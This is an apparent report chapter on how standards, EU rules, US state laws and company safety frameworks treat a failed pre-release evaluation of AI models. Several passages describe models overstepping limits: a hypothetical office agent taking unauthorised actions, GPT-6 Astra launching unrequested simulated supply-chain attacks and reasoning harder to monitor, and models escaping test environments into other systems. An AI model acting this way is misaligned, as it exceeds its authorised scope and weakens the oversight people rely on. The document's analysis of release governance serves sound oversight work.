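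QualityWeb360's *Clause 8 of ISO 9001* explains that clause 8.6 requires a company to verify that a product or service meets its requirements before release. The company may not release it to the customer until it has completed the planned checks, unless "a relevant authority" and, where applicable, the customer approve an exception. In the 2015 edition, the checks must be completed satisfactorily, so a failed test does not meet the requirement. The company must also be able to trace who authorised the release.

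Clause 8.7 covers outputs that do not meet their requirements. The company must identify and control these so that nobody uses or delivers them by mistake. In the 2015 edition, it can correct the output, hold it back or suspend supply, inform the customer, or get authorisation to accept it under a concession. It must check any corrected output again, and record the nonconformity, the action taken, any concession and who decided on the action. The final draft of the 2026 edition keeps both clauses under the same numbers, and ISO does not list either among the main changes.

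A concession is permission to use or release something that does not meet a specified requirement. ISO's vocabulary standard, ISO 9000, notes that a concession generally covers a limited quantity or period and a specific use. A factory might accept 500 slightly overlong bolts for use in one machine but not in another. For the office model, an authorised manager could permit release until 30 June to customers without shared folders. The record would show who had allowed the release, for whom and for how long.

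Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, ISO 9001 does not let a developer release a model that fails a planned check unless someone with authority approves the release. Its requirements are also harder to opt out of. A company must apply every requirement that is applicable within the scope of its system, and it may claim conformity only if the requirements it leaves out do not affect its ability or responsibility to ensure that its products conform. A developer that sells models could hardly argue that leaving out the clause on release would have no such effect.

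ISO 9001 still leaves the choice of checks largely to the company. If the developer never planned a test of unauthorised actions, failing an outsider's test would not automatically delay the release. The relevant authority may be an executive whose bonus depends on the launch. The standard uses "product" and "service" only for things intended for, or required by, a customer, so clause 8.6 would not stop a developer from giving a failed model to its own researchers. ISO/IEC 42001 covers organisations that use AI as well as those that provide it, so its weaker control on deployment could apply to that internal use.

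### The European draft for high-risk systems

Article 17 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications, to have a quality management system. It must include, among other things, procedures for testing before, during and after development, and must set out the responsibilities of management and staff. CEN and CENELEC are drafting a standard, prEN 18286, to help providers meet these requirements.

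The draft went to public enquiry on 30 October 2025, the stage in which national standards bodies collect comments and vote. A provider that follows the final standard can be presumed to meet the corresponding parts of the Act only after the European Commission has cited the published standard in the EU's Official Journal.

prEN 18286 ties the quality system to the Act, while ISO/IEC 42001 gives a company much more freedom to choose its objectives and criteria. The Act is concerned with health, safety and fundamental rights, and requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust. A provider whose system fell short of such a legal requirement would have a nonconformity even if it had set no threshold. It would still need to choose and defend most of the numbers, because the Act supplies few.

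The draft would not determine what a developer should do after a failed test of a general-purpose model such as GPT-6 Astra, which the Act regulates under separate rules. It would be relevant if a company built the model into a recruitment tool and sold the tool as a high-risk system.

### What a certification body checks

A company can follow ISO/IEC 42001 without being certified. If it wants a certificate, a certification body audits it under the general rules of ISO/IEC 17021-1 and the additional rules for AI management systems in ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO published in July 2025. These additional rules cover, among other things, the auditors' knowledge of AI and the time an audit needs. An auditor without that knowledge might accept the office model's clean retest on the old scenarios.

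DQS's *ISO 42001 explained* describes the arrangements for accrediting these certification bodies as "being progressively built out". DQS is a certification body, so it has no obvious reason to understate the progress. A customer who sees a certificate should ask whether an accreditation body has assessed the issuer for this particular standard.

The auditor looks for nonconformities in the management system. If the developer responded to a failed score by delaying the release, finding the cause, changing the training and passing a test with new scenarios, the auditor might have nothing to report. If the developer ignored its own 1% limit and released the model without recording a decision, the auditor would report a nonconformity.

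Under the 2015 edition of ISO/IEC 17021-1, a nonconformity is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and minor otherwise. One missing signature in an otherwise complete deployment plan would probably be minor, while releasing three models in a year without the planned tests would probably be major. Several minor nonconformities under the same requirement can count as a major one if together they show a systemic failure.

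For a minor nonconformity, the certification body can grant a certificate after accepting the company's plan to deal with it. For a major one, it must first verify that the company has corrected the problem and acted on the cause. If it cannot verify this within six months of the last day of the main initial audit, it must repeat that audit before recommending certification. For companies that already have a certificate, the certification body sets the deadlines.

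If a company persistently or seriously fails to meet the requirements, the certification body can suspend its certificate, usually for no more than six months, during which the certificate is invalid. If the company does not solve the problem, the certification body withdraws the certificate or narrows its scope. The company may lose customers who insist on a certificate, but the certification body cannot take a model off the market.

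The certification body may also audit too late to influence a release. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a surveillance audit at least once each calendar year except in recertification years. A developer could launch a model a month after one audit and replace it before the next. Auditors also review only samples, so they might examine the files for a different model.

A certificate covers the management system, not the model. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires certification bodies to prohibit clients from using the certification mark on a product or in any way that suggests the product conforms. A developer may say it has a certified AI management system, but should not print the mark beside a model's test scores. The certificate may not cover the whole company, because clause 4.3 of ISO/IEC 42001 lets the organisation set the boundaries of its system. Before relying on a certificate,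 a customer should check that its scope includes the team that built the model.

### Paperwork and visible overrides

A certified company can still make a dangerous product. The French manufacturer PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone while TÜV Rheinland, a German certification body, approved its quality system. PIP hid the cheaper material from the auditors, and French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice held that certification bodies had no general duty to test devices or visit unannounced, but had to act on evidence that a device might not meet the rules.

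PIP deceived its auditors, but critics of management-system standards argue that an honest company can also satisfy them with little more than paperwork. Much of Annex A supports this criticism, because it asks an organisation to "define and document" something. A company could leave unauthorised actions out of its test plan, follow the plan exactly and still have complete records. Staff who spend weeks preparing files for an audit also have less time to look for faults in the model. A large developer with a compliance department might prepare those files better than a careful small one.

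Defenders can reply that written criteria and named approvers make it easier to see when someone overrides a failed score. Suppose a developer's plan, dated 20 February, sets a limit of 1%, its March test report gives a rate of 3%, and the head of product signs the release approval on 1 April. Anyone who reads all three documents can see that the company exceeded its own limit and who allowed it. Without the plan, the head of product could claim that 3% had always been acceptable. An executive who knows this in advance might be more reluctant to sign, though a determined one would sign anyway.

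This reply works better for ISO 9001, because its 2015 edition expressly requires a record of who authorised the release and who decided on a concession. ISO/IEC 42001 requires approval from designated managers but has no equivalent rule for each release. Its optional guidance recommends that a company's AI policy include a process for exceptions, which could require a name and a reason. Neither standard helps much if the original criterion was too vague to tell whether a release overrode it.

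Without access to the records, outsiders still cannot tell whether a developer quietly fixed a problem or neglected it. A developer that followed clause 10.2 would have evidence of what it did about each nonconformity. It could show that evidence to a regulator or an embedded evaluator without publishing trade secrets, but the clause does not require it to.

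## What laws and company policies do with a failed evaluation

A developer that follows ISO/IEC 42001 can still release a model that has failed a test, as long as the right managers accept the risk. Laws and company policies can be stricter. They may require a developer to test a model, disclose the results, or withhold a model that fails, and a developer can fulfil one duty without the others. Suppose the developer of the fictional office model publishes the model's 3% rate of unauthorised actions and launches it the same day. The developer has tested the model and disclosed the result, so only a duty to withhold would have prevented the launch.

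A duty to withhold a model from release has little effect unless someone sets a threshold, judges whether the model has crossed it, and can act if the developer releases it anyway. Under most rules as of late 2026, the developer both sets the threshold and judges the result.

### The European Code of Practice

Under the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a provider that signs the safety and security chapter may develop, sell or use a model only if it has determined that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. Systemic risks are large-scale dangers to the public, such as a model that helps with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or one that people can no longer control. The newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026) counted 29 signatories to the Code in February, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

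The office model's 3% would probably not matter under the Code, because editing a colleague's spreadsheet does not endanger the public. If the same model switched off its monitoring tools in 3% of trials, the provider would have to consider whether this was evidence of a loss of control.

The provider sets the threshold by defining measurable tiers for each of the main systemic risks. The tiers are based on what a model can do and, if the provider chooses, on how it tends to behave. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. The provider also describes the safeguards each tier would need and justifies its claim that the tiers and safeguards keep the risks acceptable.

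In METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model reaches the cyber tier if it has a 50% chance of solving hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before releasing such a model, the developer would have to check the identity of anyone who wanted to use its advanced hacking abilities, watch for criminal use, and train the model to refuse harmful requests. The model fails if these safeguards are too weak for its tier, not simply because it reached the tier.

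METR wrote this for a hypothetical developer and does not necessarily endorse the numbers. Another company could choose 20 hours instead of eight, and no figure in the Code would rule that out.

The provider must also leave a safety margin for improvements in the model after the test, testers who did not bring out its full ability, and users who get round the safeguards. The Code's margin is broader than a laboratory's guard band, which usually covers only the uncertainty of the measurement. In the biology example from the section on thresholds, a model answered 52% of hazardous questions correctly when the limit was 60%. With a margin of ten percentage points for poor prompting, the provider would have to treat this as crossing the limit. However, the Code requires only an "appropriate" margin, so a provider could argue for a much smaller one.

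The provider also judges the result. The outside evaluators it must normally involve supply evidence but do not decide whether the risks are acceptable. If the provider finds the risks unacceptable, or can reasonably foresee that they soon will be, it may not proceed until it has dealt with them. It must keep the model off the market, or restrict, withdraw or recall it, as necessary, then add safeguards and repeat the full risk assessment.

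A failed assessment therefore stops a particular version of a model under particular conditions. The provider can release the model later with better safeguards, or to fewer people. Unlike the release clause of ISO 9001, the rule also covers models used only internally, so a provider could not avoid it by giving a failed model only to its own researchers.

#### What the AI Office receives, and when

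A signatory explains its decision to the European Commission's AI Office in a Model Report. It gives a detailed justification for treating the risks as acceptable and describes the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It includes all test results relevant to understanding the risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. It also describes how it decided to proceed, and whether and how outside evaluators influenced the decision.

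These requirements make it harder for a provider to quietly ignore a bad score. If an outside evaluator found a serious danger, the provider would have to explain in its report to the AI Office why the risk was acceptable, and include any available report from the evaluator, subject to confidentiality agreements. But the Code does not require the AI Office to approve a model before release, and the Office may not see the explanation until launch day. If the Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the provider may send a shorter interim report first and the full report up to 15 business days late.

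A result that arrives after launch can lead the provider to reconsider its decision to release the model. The provider must update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something, such as a serious incident or a better testing method, has materially undermined its justification for the release. If it plans to change the model in a way that requires an update, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

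#### Responsibility inside the provider

The Code also requires a provider to decide who is responsible for what. Samwald and colleagues distinguish four responsibilities and describe an arrangement that a provider can adopt so that the AI Office will presume compliance.

An executive such as the head of research *owns* the risk and manages the danger their own work creates. Another executive, perhaps a chief risk officer, *supports and monitors* that work and must not also run research or products. A board committee *oversees* the whole process. Someone such as the head of internal audit gives the board *assurance*, an informed opinion on whether the process is adequate.

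This addresses a weakness in ISO/IEC 42001, which lets managers accept a risk even if they are on the team that wants to launch. Under the Code's model arrangement, at least one executive who has no product to sell would see the office model's results. The arrangement does not expressly give that executive a veto, so the chief executive could still overrule them.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, identifies the measure on these four responsibilities as the one that most needs clarification. It offers a legal interpretation, comparisons with other safety-critical industries and a detailed checklist. A checklist could help an auditor check, for instance, whether a risk officer has enough staff to read the test logs.

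The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that a provider can leave the Code at any time. The provider would still have to assess and reduce systemic risks under the AI Act, and to show by other means that it was doing so.

### When a rival has released something as dangerous

Some developers reserve the right to relax their own limits if a competitor releases a dangerous model first. Lawyers and policy staff call this a marginal-risk clause, because it is based only on the risk that one more model would add.

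The reasoning has some merit. If a model gives substantial help with hacking, but criminals can already buy equally good help from a rival, withholding the model would protect few people and deprive honest customers of something useful. But the developer has to establish that the rival's model is as dangerous, and it profits from reaching that conclusion. If three developers each cite the other two, all their limits can rise without anyone deciding that the higher risk is acceptable.

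On 17 July 2026, the AI Office told the Code's signatories to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. Digital Magazin, a German publication, reports that the AI Office wants strict evidence and procedures, and that merely pointing to competitors would not be enough. It also reports that the office had not yet presented a final method for deciding whether a rival's model is less safe.

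A provider that cites a rival therefore cannot be sure the AI Office will accept the argument. But "exceptional" is hard to apply when several companies release stronger models every few months. A useful test would be whether the provider can name the rival's model, produce results from the same evaluation for both models, and show which safeguards it is keeping.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

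On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can now assess a model itself instead of relying on the provider's assessment.

The Commission usually starts by requesting documents. Under Article 91 of the Act, reprinted in SpringLex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024), it may ask for the records a provider must keep and any further information it needs to assess compliance. If that information is insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office may test the model or have independent experts test it under the European Commission's *Article 92*.

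The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission require access to the model's weights (its stored parameters), the infrastructure that runs it, and anything the provider's employees can see. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the testers are doing. When it chooses experts, it considers shared owners and staff, and contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months.

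Evaluators appointed in this way do not need the developer's goodwill, because a developer that disliked their last report could not refuse them access to the next model without risking a fine. The Commission also chooses the tests, so the developer controls neither the method nor the choice of evaluator.

Article 93 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is necessary and appropriate. The Commission may also ask for safeguards if its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level. The provider can offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make these binding. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply with its requests.

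*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of global turnover or €15 million. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, 3% would be €600 million. The provider has at least 21 days to respond to the Commission's preliminary findings, so a fine could come long after a launch.

The Commission can act faster where there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects. It can then order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. This is the strongest power over release in any of the instruments described here. A failed score does not automatically trigger it, because the Commission must also find at first sight that the provider has infringed the Act. The Commission also has to learn of the danger in time, and a signatory can wait until the model's release to send the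 AI Office the test results, even if it sent its general framework before the launch.

#### Enforcement so far

In August, the Commission asked the leading AI companies what safety measures they had, how they used outside experts to test their models, and how they monitored models already on the market. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said on 9 November that all had replied and that the AI Office was analysing the answers.

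By then, the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about models that broke out of test environments and entered other companies' systems. It sent them on 6 November, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, and asked how many incidents had happened, which had occurred in Europe, which models were involved and what the companies had changed. Providers must report serious incidents, and Virkkunen said they had done so. But she told reporters that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

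In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the EU as "investigating" the two companies. In November, Virkkunen spoke only of requests for information and said that opening investigations was also possible. The Commission was therefore still at an early stage three months after it gained its powers.

The Commission may also face a legal dispute over how far the Act reaches. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree on this, and Euronews asks whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. The Act's rules for these models centre on those that a provider places on the EU market. A version that has run only in a laboratory in California has no European customers, even if it breaks into a European company. The Code does cover development and internal use, but the Commission might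 struggle to enforce that part if the Act applied only to models on the market.

Martino Lena (2026) makes a more basic criticism in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, arguing that the AI Office enforces rules whose key terms the providers still partly define, such as what counts as adequate justification. She proposes that it publish a list of the points where developers must make value judgements, such as when to stop testing, and require every provider to explain its choice at each one. The AI Office could then compare providers and notice, for example, if one stops testing much earlier than the rest. Providers would still choose their own thresholds, since she considers fixed safety standards overly optimistic while the technology is changing so fast.

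### American state laws and the White House Accord

American rules rely much more on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most fully to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a framework that describes their thresholds for catastrophic risk and how they review test results before deciding to release a model. When they release one, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far third parties were involved, though the law does not require them to involve any.

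New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have banned large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a voluntary agreement that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*.

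| Instrument | Who sets the threshold | Who judges the result | Must release stop? | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer, in its framework | The developer | Only if the developer's own framework says so | The state's attorney general, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | The developer, in its framework | The developer | Only if the developer's own framework says so | The state's attorney general, with penalties of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat |
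| White House Accord | Each company | Each company, with an external auditor | No legal duty | No court; Trump said he would name someone to oversee it |

SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes, so a promise in that framework to withhold a model that fails a test becomes a legal duty. If the office model's developer had promised in its framework not to release a model with a failure rate above 1%, the attorney general could seek a penalty if the developer released the model at 3%. This requirement gives a cautious legal department a reason to keep the promises vague. A developer may also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

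A $1 million penalty is small for a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It might still matter, because a court case would reveal documents the company prefers to keep private.

The annual audits in Illinois's SB 315 can show that a developer broke its own rules, which is valuable where the law makes those rules binding, but they will often come after customers have been using the model for months. California's new auditor laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, regulate or recognise auditors but likewise do not make a passing score a condition of release.

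### What developers promise to do

Anthropic once had the firmest policy. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause developing more capable models if its safeguards had not kept up. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

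Anthropic's main reason was that if one careful developer paused, less careful ones would set the pace, which could make the world less safe. It added that evaluations often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that governments had been slow to act. The argument about competitors resembles a marginal-risk clause and shares its weakness, which is that the company judges its rivals for itself. The difficulty of evaluation is a good reason to distrust a rigid threshold, but it does not favour release over delay. If a test cannot show whether a model is dangerous, a developer that bears the burden of proof would have to wait.

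The new policy relies on roadmaps that describe planned safeguards and on reports that explain the risks of Anthropic's models. These disclose more than a promise alone would, but bind the company less. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for embedded evaluators, industry coordination and global cooperation. Anthropic committed unilaterally only to the evaluators. It was free to decide both whether to make that commitment and whether to give the UK AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release. Martino Lena points out that the company had released the model without giving that access a few days before Amodei's call.

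The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to have sufficient safeguards before it releases a model at the High level, and also while it develops one at the Critical level. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership then decides, with oversight from a board committee. Under a marginal-risk clause, OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards, but it must say so publicly and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, Axios reported that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules.

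Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework works in a similar way. The September 2025 version defines Critical Capability Levels, such as the ability to give substantial help with a large cyberattack. If a model reaches one, the company prepares a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk enough. It releases the model to the public only after an internal governance body finds the safety case adequate. The framework also warns that one company's precautions are less valuable if others do not adopt them.

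At all three companies, insiders set the threshold and judge the result, and the policies give no outside evaluator a veto. METR's example framework would give one, by requiring a developer to get approval from both a governance board and a third-party organisation before using a model with strong AI research abilities internally. The developer would still choose the third party unless the policy or a law said otherwise.

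### The two Astra decisions

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, with its most advanced cyber functions restricted, on 3 September 2026. The UK AI Security Institute published its adverse results on 28 September.

The institute had tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for in 29.2% of runs. Such an attack tampers with software that the real target depends on. The attacks were simulated, and their targets were outside the scope of the task. The rate for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 6.3%.

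OpenAI released the model with filters on, so these figures indicate what it might do if the filters failed or if someone inside the company ran it without them, not how the released product behaves. The result is still awkward for OpenAI, because Astra had done much better than Sol in the company's own simulation of the Hugging Face attack. The two sets of tests used different scenarios, so both results can be right. Together they suggest that Astra had improved in the situation OpenAI was worried about but had not become reliable in general.

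OpenAI also found before the release that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, and it reported this in the system card. Martino Lena notes that OpenAI released the model anyway, treated its alignment as the main safeguard, and said it would not accept a further loss of monitorability. No published threshold had set in advance how much loss was too much. The institute later found that the model launches attacks nobody asked for, which makes its alignment a poor choice of main safeguard.

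The British institute published its score after OpenAI had made its release decision, so the published score could not have bound that decision. OpenAI may have seen some of the findings earlier, since the institute was testing a pre-release model under a voluntary agreement, but OpenAI named no outside party with a vote on the release. The score could still have an effect after release under the European Code. If OpenAI's report to the AI Office had relied on Astra staying within its task, the institute's finding would be a strong reason to update the report.

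News that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra came on 28 September, the same day as the institute's results. OpenAI had planned to release the model publicly in October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. In the company's internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. The office model's 12 failures were the same kind of behaviour, but in this case the behaviour did keep a model from the public.

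However, the test and the decision were both OpenAI's own. The report did not mention an outside score, a published failure rate or an order from a regulator. The embedded evaluators OpenAI signed up in November came too late to take part. The British results seem unlikely to have contributed, despite the timing, because they concerned the earlier model and OpenAI must have made its decision before the press reported it.

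If OpenAI had chosen to release GPT-6.1 Astra despite the failed tests, the White House Accord would not have given anyone the legal power to stop it. California's attorney general could have sought a penalty afterwards if the release had breached OpenAI's published framework. The European Commission could have blocked the model in the EU beforehand, but only if it had learned of the results in time and found both an urgent danger and an apparent breach of the AI Act.

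## How strongly a failed score should bind the release

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests went badly, but it could have chosen to release the model. A binding rule would limit that choice. Proposed and adopted rules differ greatly in how much discretion they leave the developer.

### Six rules, from weakest to strongest

| Rule | What a failed score requires | Who makes the final decision |
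|---|---|---|
| Publish | The developer publishes the result | The developer's managers |
| Release but explain | It also publishes its reasons for going ahead | The developer's managers |
| Release with restrictions | It limits the users, tools or uses | The developer's managers, who also choose the limits |
| Fix and retest first | It tries to remove the cause and repeats the test before deciding | The developer's managers, once they have the new score |
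| Concession | It holds the model back unless a named executive or the board signs an exception | The person or board that signs |
| Outside veto | It holds the model back unless an outside body agrees | The outside body |

A duty to publish or explain works through other people's reactions. Customers may stay away, and a journalist may ask why the company's reasons are so thin. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that some regulatory frameworks already require companies' reports on their models to include their reasons for proceeding.

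A developer can restrict a model by releasing it gradually, admitting only approved users, or keeping it on its own servers instead of letting people download it. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) offers a way to choose between restricting a model and fixing it first, by testing it with and without its safeguards. If the model has a dangerous ability but consistently refuses to use it once the safeguards are on, restricted access through the developer's servers may be safe enough. If it still helps with dangerous requests, it needs stronger safeguards before any release. A model that lacks the ability may be safe to release even if it agrees to help.

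The fix-and-retest rule, as defined here, requires the developer to fix the model and retest it, but not to pass the retest. If the model fails a second time, the same managers can still release it. A version that required a pass would be stricter than a concession, which allows a failing model onto the market.

Amazon's policy resembles a concession rule. Its senior leaders review the evaluation of a model's safeguards as part of a "go/no-go decision", according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The testers report any result above a critical threshold to the head of the team that developed the model, the chief security officer and the lawyers. Amazon scored only 10% in the paper for designating people who can advise and challenge management on risk. Because "senior leadership" is a group, an outsider could not tell which person had accepted a failed score.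 Requiring one named person to accept it would make the responsibility harder to spread.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes an outside veto, under which regulators could eventually use independent tests to decide whether to authorise high-risk models. If the tests did not show that a model was acceptably safe, the regulator could require more tests, more safeguards or further training. The developer could still withhold a model that the regulator had approved.

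### The argument for a binding rule

The case for the stronger rules rests on four premises:

1. The test measures something that matters.
2. The threshold marks unacceptable risk.
3. The evaluator is credible.
4. Commercial pressure biases the developer's judgement at release.

If the test, the threshold and the evaluator are all sound, a failed score is good evidence that the release would be too dangerous. If managers are under pressure to launch, they will probably give that evidence too little weight, so someone else should make the decision or a rule should settle it in advance. But a rule is justified only if it would not do more harm than it prevents, which depends on how developers and evaluators respond to it.

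Evaluators can measure the wrong thing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that a test may omit relevant abilities, cover too few conditions, or examine components separately when the danger comes from combining them. A test scenario can also be so contrived that failing it doesn't predict how the model will behave in ordinary work.

However, most of these faults make a pass less trustworthy without casting doubt on a failure. A test that overlooks half of a model's dangerous abilities will pass too many models. A contrived scenario can produce a false failure, but the developer can check for this by running the model in realistic versions of the task. The office model's developer would struggle to argue that its test was contrived, because shared folders are common in offices.

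Setting a maximum score for release seldom sets a maximum level of risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes a model's capabilities as easier to evaluate than its risk, but an imperfect proxy for it. Two models with the same hacking score can pose very different risks if one developer checks its users' identities and the other lets anyone download the model.

The legal alcohol limit for drivers is also a proxy. Some people drive well slightly above it and others drive badly below it, but drivers can't argue their own case at the roadside. A proxy can justify a binding rule if it tracks the risk reasonably well and case-by-case judgement would go wrong more often. The paper suggests using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, which would tie the score more closely to the harm. This argument for a binding rule is much weaker when a threshold has no such basis.

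Irregular's open test network showed that well-known evaluators make mistakes, and evaluators also have interests of their own. Under a binding rule, a small organisation's error could keep a useful model from millions of people.

If the developer appealed a failed score, a second evaluator could repeat the disputed test on a frozen copy of the model within ten working days, while the developer held the release. A false alarm would then delay the release by up to two weeks. An appeal works only if a second qualified evaluator exists, and for some risks there may be none.

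Developers have commercial reasons to be careful. Brundage and colleagues credit commercial aviation's exceptional safety record partly to the industry sharing the public's interest in safety, since fewer people would fly if it were dangerous. Managers may also know something that a rule doesn't account for, such as a new filter that prevents the failure.

But a delayed launch costs money immediately, while an accident may never happen or may mainly hurt other people. Boeing had good reason to fear a crash when it developed the 737 MAX airliner. Yet senior managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room, and the company rewarded the chief project engineer with stock options for keeping to the schedule, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). One case cannot show how common such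 pressure is, but it shows that fear of a disaster may not be enough. Under a concession rule, managers could still present what they know to someone whose pay does not depend on the launch.

The argument for blocking a release is strongest when a model clearly fails on a serious behaviour in a realistic scenario. A minor fault gives little reason to block one.

### Side effects and how to limit them

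A binding rule makes a pass more valuable, so developers would have more reason to train their models specifically to pass the test. Evaluators can counter this by keeping their scenarios secret, and Brundage and colleagues want secure test environments that prevent the developer from observing or influencing the tests. But a developer will find it harder to fix a failure it cannot see, and the evaluator needs new scenarios for every retest. If the office model passed only on its fifth attempt, the evaluator would have written 100 scenarios instead of 20.

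Developers might also shop for a lenient evaluator. Suppose three evaluators each have a 20% chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model, and their errors are independent. A developer that tries all three and publishes only the best result has a 49% chance of a pass. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues suggest in *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024) that auditors chosen by the companies they audit tend to be lenient, as many were in Gujarat, and that auditors appointed by a public body have more reason to do good work.

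Having a public body appoint the evaluator would make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient one, but Stein and colleagues expect this arrangement to be less flexible. A simpler design would let developers choose their evaluator, but require them to register the choice before testing and forbid them to switch after a bad result. The evaluator would still have an incentive to please the developer in order to win the next contract.

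A developer that sets its own threshold can choose one it expects to pass. A regulator could prevent this by setting minimum standards for the most serious behaviours. But the regulator would know less about the models than their developers do, and a poorly chosen standard could remain in force for years.

The evaluator would come under more pressure too. If a delay costs a developer $50 million a month in sales, an evaluator with a $500,000 contract could cause a monthly loss 100 times its fee by failing the model. One remedy is for the evaluator to report the counts and another body to apply the rule. This takes longer and gives the developer another organisation to lobby, and the second body might miss a doubt that the evaluator would have noticed.

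Finally, a developer whose model fails a test could lose customers to a rival that never tested. *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) proposes a consortium of developers and evaluators that would coordinate responses to evaluation results, so a careful developer might not have to hold back its model alone. But the consortium would include companies whose own launches were at stake, and other companies could refuse to join.

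Governments could also include audits in their purchasing requirements, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. This would put some pressure on developers outside the consortium, but only those that want government customers. A law covering every large developer would remove more of the advantage, but it would take longer to pass and might not cover foreign rivals.

### Medicines and the Boeing 737 MAX

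In the United States, a company generally may not sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it. The company usually designs and pays for the trials, but the FDA reviews the evidence and decides. The company must show that the medicine is safe and effective for its intended use, so an inconclusive trial counts against approval.

Approval regulation gives an outside body a veto over release, but a bad test result does not automatically lead to a ban. The FDA, for example, can approve a cancer drug with severe side effects if the expected benefits outweigh them. *Certified Safe* (2024) calls for serious consideration of approval regulation for frontier AI and recommends preparatory steps before regulators apply it to actual models.

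The veto can delay a drug that turns out to work, and patients may die while they wait. The regulator can still make a questionable decision. In 2021 the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, although ten of its eleven outside advisers had voted against accepting the one successful trial as the main evidence that the drug worked, and the other was uncertain. Requiring approval would also be harder for AI, because a drug keeps the same ingredients while a developer may update a model every few weeks.

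The government must also certify the design of an American aircraft before airlines can use it to carry passengers. But the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing employees check on its behalf whether a design meets the rules. These employees know the aircraft well but depend on Boeing for their jobs.

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS, a new flight-control feature that pushed the nose down.

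Boeing had evidence of the danger years earlier. In 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and found the condition "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing had no legal duty to share this evidence with the FAA. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that four of the Boeing employees representing the FAA knew of it, but found no sign that any had told the agency.

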